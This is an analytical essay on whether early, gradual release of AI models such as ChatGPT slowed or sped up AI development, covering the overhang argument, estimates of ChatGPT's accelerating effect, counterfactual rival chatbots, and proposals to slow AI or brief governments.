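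The benefits Altman describes come from a small gap between the AI that companies have and the AI that the public has seen. A company can narrow this gap by releasing its models sooner or by waiting longer before training the next one. Waiting would give people the same chance to get used to AI without attracting new investors. So the argument for gradual release doesn't by itself show that companies should move fast.

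Mass release has not closed the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do. About three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* called that gap "immense". OpenAI also did not always welcome the regulation that early releases were supposed to make possible. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a white paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system under the AI Act.

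### Why a company might hurry

The benefits of gradual release are not enough on their own to support Altman's preference for short timelines. A 2023 reconstruction of his argument by two writers relies on four premises.

| Premise | Main reasons | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than an abrupt one | Rules and research can keep up, and each generation of AI can help make the next one safe | More companies and countries get powerful AI |
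| Takeoff is more likely to be slow if it starts soon | Only a few companies lead, all of them Western and most of them worried about the risks; little computing power is lying idle | Early success may attract less careful companies |
| Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it | Researchers can study powerful systems, and lawmakers tend to respond to things that already exist | Companies and governments may waste the time |
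| People can get through such a takeoff safely | Companies can slow down when tests reveal a danger, and AI can do much of the safety research | Nobody knows how hard alignment is |

The writers admit that a slow takeoff would be safer still if it started later. Their case for hurrying therefore depends on the second premise, that waiting would make a slow takeoff less likely. For example, a ban on large training runs might let computing power accumulate until somebody used it all at once.

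This premise has held up poorly. Within two years of the argument's publication, China's DeepSeek had nearly caught up with OpenAI, and Mistral and xAI had also begun competing. The strategy helped end the conditions that were supposed to justify it, because ChatGPT's success encouraged new competitors.

One reader defended acceleration with a calculation. If alignment is hard and takeoff is naturally fast, acceleration might cut the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. If alignment is merely tricky and overhangs matter a lot, acceleration might raise it from 5% to 50%. Someone who thinks these cases equally likely should expect a 25% chance of survival with acceleration and 3% without it. But that gain depends on the reader's guess that acceleration would make survival ten times as likely in the second case, which is the point in dispute.

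### The overhang argument in numbers

Christiano used the overhang argument to defend his research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a language model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a first step towards better safety methods, and the company later used it to train ChatGPT.

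Some people in the AI safety community thought reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had made AI more profitable and so hastened the danger. Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) replies that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer. Progress would have been slower for a while, then "faster and more abrupt" once they realised their mistake. Similarly, Christiano would rather the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because that would leave less room for a sudden increase in spending.

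Suppose a dollar buys twice as much computing power each year, and nobody can spend more than $10 billion on training a model. In one world, spending rises tenfold a year until it reaches this limit. In the other, investors ignore AI for five years and then spend $10 billion at once. The table shows the computation used to train the largest model, as a multiple of the amount in year 0.

| Year | Steady spending | Computation | Sudden spending | Computation |
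|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 1 | $10 million | 1 |
| 1 | $100 million | 20 | $10 million | 2 |
| 2 | $1 billion | 400 | $10 million | 4 |
| 3 | $10 billion | 8,000 | $10 million | 8 |
| 4 | $10 billion | 16,000 | $10 million | 16 |
| 5 | $10 billion | 32,000 | $10 million | 32 |
| 6 | $10 billion | 64,000 | $10 billion | 64,000 |

If AI starts to alarm people at 8,000 and becomes dangerous at 64,000, both worlds reach the dangerous level in year 6. Steady spending gives people three years to prepare after the alarm, while sudden spending gives them less than one.

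This result depends on the spending limit and on computing power getting cheaper at the same rate in both worlds. If the early boom pays for research that makes a dollar go four times as far each year from year 3, steady spending produces dangerous AI after four and a half years. People then have a year and a half of warning, still more than in the other world, but they have lost a year and a half overall. If investors are also willing to spend $100 billion in year 4, dangerous AI arrives within a year of the alarm and most of the benefit disappears.

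Christiano put rough numbers on this trade in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, also from 2023. He guessed that if better agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks step by step) sped up AI by a day now, later progress would slow by half a day, though anything from 0 to 0.9 days seemed reasonable to him. At half a day, the trade would break even if a later day were worth twice as much as an early one. At a tenth of a day, a later day would have to be worth ten times as much.

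Christiano thought a later day was probably worth at least twice as much as an earlier one for technical research, and even more for policy. He still strongly discouraged people from trying to make AI safer by improving agents.

These guesses matter less than a point made in a footnote to the post, that the time given back must average zero across all inputs to AI progress, because speeding up everything by a day just brings powerful AI a day closer. Only inputs that investors have neglected can give time back. The overhang argument may therefore justify speeding up one part of AI development, but not the whole.

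### How much did ChatGPT speed things up?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed Christiano's account of RLHF. He thought RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as roughly $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was free and easy to use. He thought training the model to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect as RLHF.

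The evidence is mixed. A few days before ChatGPT, OpenAI released another RLHF model to developers, and it caused far less excitement. That supports Christiano's emphasis on access, although a few days is a short test. Character.AI's chatbots also impressed people, apparently without depending much on RLHF. But Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved so erratically in February 2023 that Habryka considered it commercially unviable. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he was guessing from outside the company.

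Ngo sides with Habryka in the 2026 retrospective *What just happened?*, citing OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But that comparison used the original GPT-3, so it does not show how much better RLHF is than training on good examples. OpenAI had also trained the smaller model to please the people judging it.

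Christiano and Habryka disagreed less about the money. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept that, and guessed that AGI would have come 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money was unusually likely to go into AGI research.

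If politicians would otherwise have started paying attention to AI when GPT-4 came out, ChatGPT got their attention about 15 weeks earlier. Subtracting Christiano's estimate of the time lost leaves governments a net gain of 11 to 14 weeks. Subtracting Habryka's leaves somewhere between a gain of seven weeks and a loss of one. Both men were guessing in early 2023, before most of the investment boom, and nobody knows how much of that boom ChatGPT caused.

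### Ngo's criticism of overhang reasoning

Ngo, who was at OpenAI at the time, now considers ChatGPT's launch one of the events that most accelerated AI. In *What just happened?* he complains that people used overhangs to justify whatever they already wanted to do. They chose an input to speed up, such as algorithms, investment or public understanding, and assumed something else would hold progress back later. Once people have found reasons to speed up every input, nothing is left to hold progress back. Christiano's footnote implies the same thing.

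Ngo thinks it is more natural to assume that people who start earlier get further. Early progress may also compound, because better AI helps build the next system. Chip supply was the most plausible limit, but companies are now spending enormous sums to expand it. Ngo remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a compute overhang. Ngo stopped believing this was Altman's real motive when he heard that Altman planned to raise huge sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power.

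One reader replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument, which is about how fast AI improves once it reaches a given level, not when it gets there. If development starts earlier, AI can reach every level sooner and still take more months to go from alarming to dangerous, because fewer chips exist at the earlier date. The reader thought this would be true even if AI began to improve itself through software alone.

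With this reply, the argument holds up logically, but the timing still looks poor. Another reader pointed out that AI may start to automate its own research just when spending on chips is growing fastest. Sam Marks leads the Anthropic team that studies how people can supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check. He defended much of Christiano's record but called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect". His criticism carries some weight because he works for a company that could use those arguments to defend its own pace.

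### Would someone else have released a chatbot?

Defenders of ChatGPT's release often say that a competitor would soon have launched something similar. This claim can be partly checked against what other companies were planning in 2022.

Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the company finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, but that Amodei was too worried about the consequences to release it. According to NDTV, Amodei said in 2026 that he had wanted to avoid starting an arms race, and that Anthropic lost its lead in the market as a result. Someone who discussed the company's policy with Amodei in October 2022 understood that it would build frontier models for research but release only its second-best ones. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had already started the race.

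DeepMind had built a similar chatbot, Sparrow, and was considering a limited trial in 2023. Meta had opened BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022, and it drew little excitement. The technology was spreading, but the company with the strongest known rival chatbot had chosen not to use its head start. The public would probably have had a good chatbot by the end of 2023 anyway, most likely from OpenAI itself.

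The companies' plans also affected each other. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had rushed out features it would otherwise have launched with GPT-4. One LessWrong commenter gave a 30% chance that ChatGPT owed a lot to someone at OpenAI seeing or hearing about a Claude demonstration. If so, Anthropic helped start the race just by building Claude.

Ngo has a different objection to the claim that someone else would have done it. Researchers who worried about AI risk had important roles in developing ChatGPT, Sparrow and Claude. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a system that could search the web. Some of these researchers had joined the WebGPT project because they hoped it would make AI more honest. If each group went ahead because it expected the others to, they could in principle have agreed to wait.

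Several researchers noticed early on that GPT-3 reasons better if it writes out its steps, and some kept quiet to avoid speeding up AI. According to Christiano, people discovered the technique independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release. It became widely known anyway, and a researcher who had urged colleagues not to publicise it now doubts that keeping quiet made a difference.

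Other claims about ChatGPT vary in how easy they are to test.

| Claim | Possible test | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A rival would soon have released a similar chatbot | Internal release plans from 2022 | Anthropic had one and held it back |
| RLHF made ChatGPT popular | Offer users the same model with and without RLHF | Rough comparisons between different models |
| ChatGPT brought in new investment | Compare company budgets from just before and just after the launch | Informed guesses |
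| A later launch would have been a bigger shock | None, because nobody can rerun history | Only arguments |

The last claim is important to OpenAI's case. If the company had waited until March 2023 to release a chatbot, research would have continued and the public's first good chatbot would have run on GPT-4, which might have caused more alarm. But the leading companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed during those months, so the delay might have kept some competitors out without leaving AI much further ahead of public understanding.

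Governments also started responding sooner because of the early launch, which is one of its more concrete benefits. The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act in June 2023, so a launch three months later would have left it three months instead of six to write rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT.

### Slowing AI directly

Three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Grace (2022) asked in *Let's think about slowing down AI* why people who feared AI had hardly considered trying to slow it down. Dafoe had listed Grace among the sceptics about sudden progress, so her essay shows that someone can expect gradual progress without wanting to speed it up.

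Grace saw a double standard in people around her, who thought it reasonable to spend 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superhuman AI but hopelessly ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. Her idea of slowing AI down included measures short of a worldwide ban. Funders could support less risky research, companies could agree in advance when to pause, and governments could limit the supply of chips.

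Some objections Grace lists are versions of the overhang argument. Faster work might make progress smoother, or force it to be slower later. Safety research might also be useful only shortly before dangerous AI arrives, in which case extra time now would be worth little. Others feared that restraint would give the lead to less careful companies or countries, or antagonise friends at the AI companies.

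Grace answers that valuable technologies are often delayed. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Human cloning has hardly advanced anywhere, even though no global treaty bans it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

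These examples are good evidence that restraint is possible. They are weaker evidence against the overhang argument, because a sudden increase in funding could not have improved most of these technologies a thousandfold within a year. Grace had no strong view on whether any particular attempt to slow AI was worthwhile, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

Grace also suspected that people treat a delay as worthless unless it lasts forever. This is a fair criticism of the claim that someone else would have released a chatbot anyway. A six-month delay would have been worth something if governments or safety researchers had used it well, though few officials were paying attention to AI before ChatGPT.

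OpenAI has since moved partway towards Grace's position. Its *Built for broad benefit* supports an organisation that could help the world coordinate, including by "slowing frontier development when needed". But it also says OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher, and that AI may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. Such coordination would have to be working before then to slow the stage that Altman expected to go fastest.

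### Informing governments without a mass release

If the main purpose of early release is to prepare governments, a company could inform them in other ways.

| Method | Who learns about the AI | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass release | Everyone, including investors and rivals | Voters can judge for themselves | Attracts money and competitors |
| Private briefings | Selected officials | Quick, and reveals little to rivals | Officials rely on the company's account |
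| Published evaluations | Anyone who reads them | Outsiders can compare models over time | May show rivals what to build |
| Restricted access | Selected testers or customers | They can check the company's claims | The company usually chooses them |

Officials who depend on companies for information may also pick up the companies' arguments. Slides posted online by the Department of Energy (2023) repeat OpenAI's case for a gradual transition almost word for word.

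Published evaluations are a compromise between briefings and mass release. Christiano's 2023 post on agents, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, mainly defended publishing them. He guessed that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up AI. People at AI companies already know roughly what their models can do, so evaluations mostly inform outsiders. Christiano had founded the group running such tests, so he was not a neutral judge. But one commenter who disagreed with him about the safety of agents still thought that sharing the information was good overall.

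A mathematical model of AI races partly supports this view. In the model, letting competitors see each other's progress is at least as safe as secrecy unless extra investment is very likely to decide who wins. But real evaluations can reveal more than a competitor's position in the race. Detailed results and access to an AI model may show rivals which research to copy, or help them train their own models on its answers.

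Soares raised the more basic problem that nobody had a workable plan for responding if they learned that dangerous abilities had arrived. Better information does not help much if the people who receive it have no power to act or don't know what to do.

Claude Mythos is the best evidence that governments can react without a mass release, since officials responded within weeks to a model that hardly anyone could use. But by then they had watched chatbots improve for more than three years. Years of private briefings before ChatGPT had produced much less action, so Mythos does not show that briefings and restricted access would have been enough in 2022.
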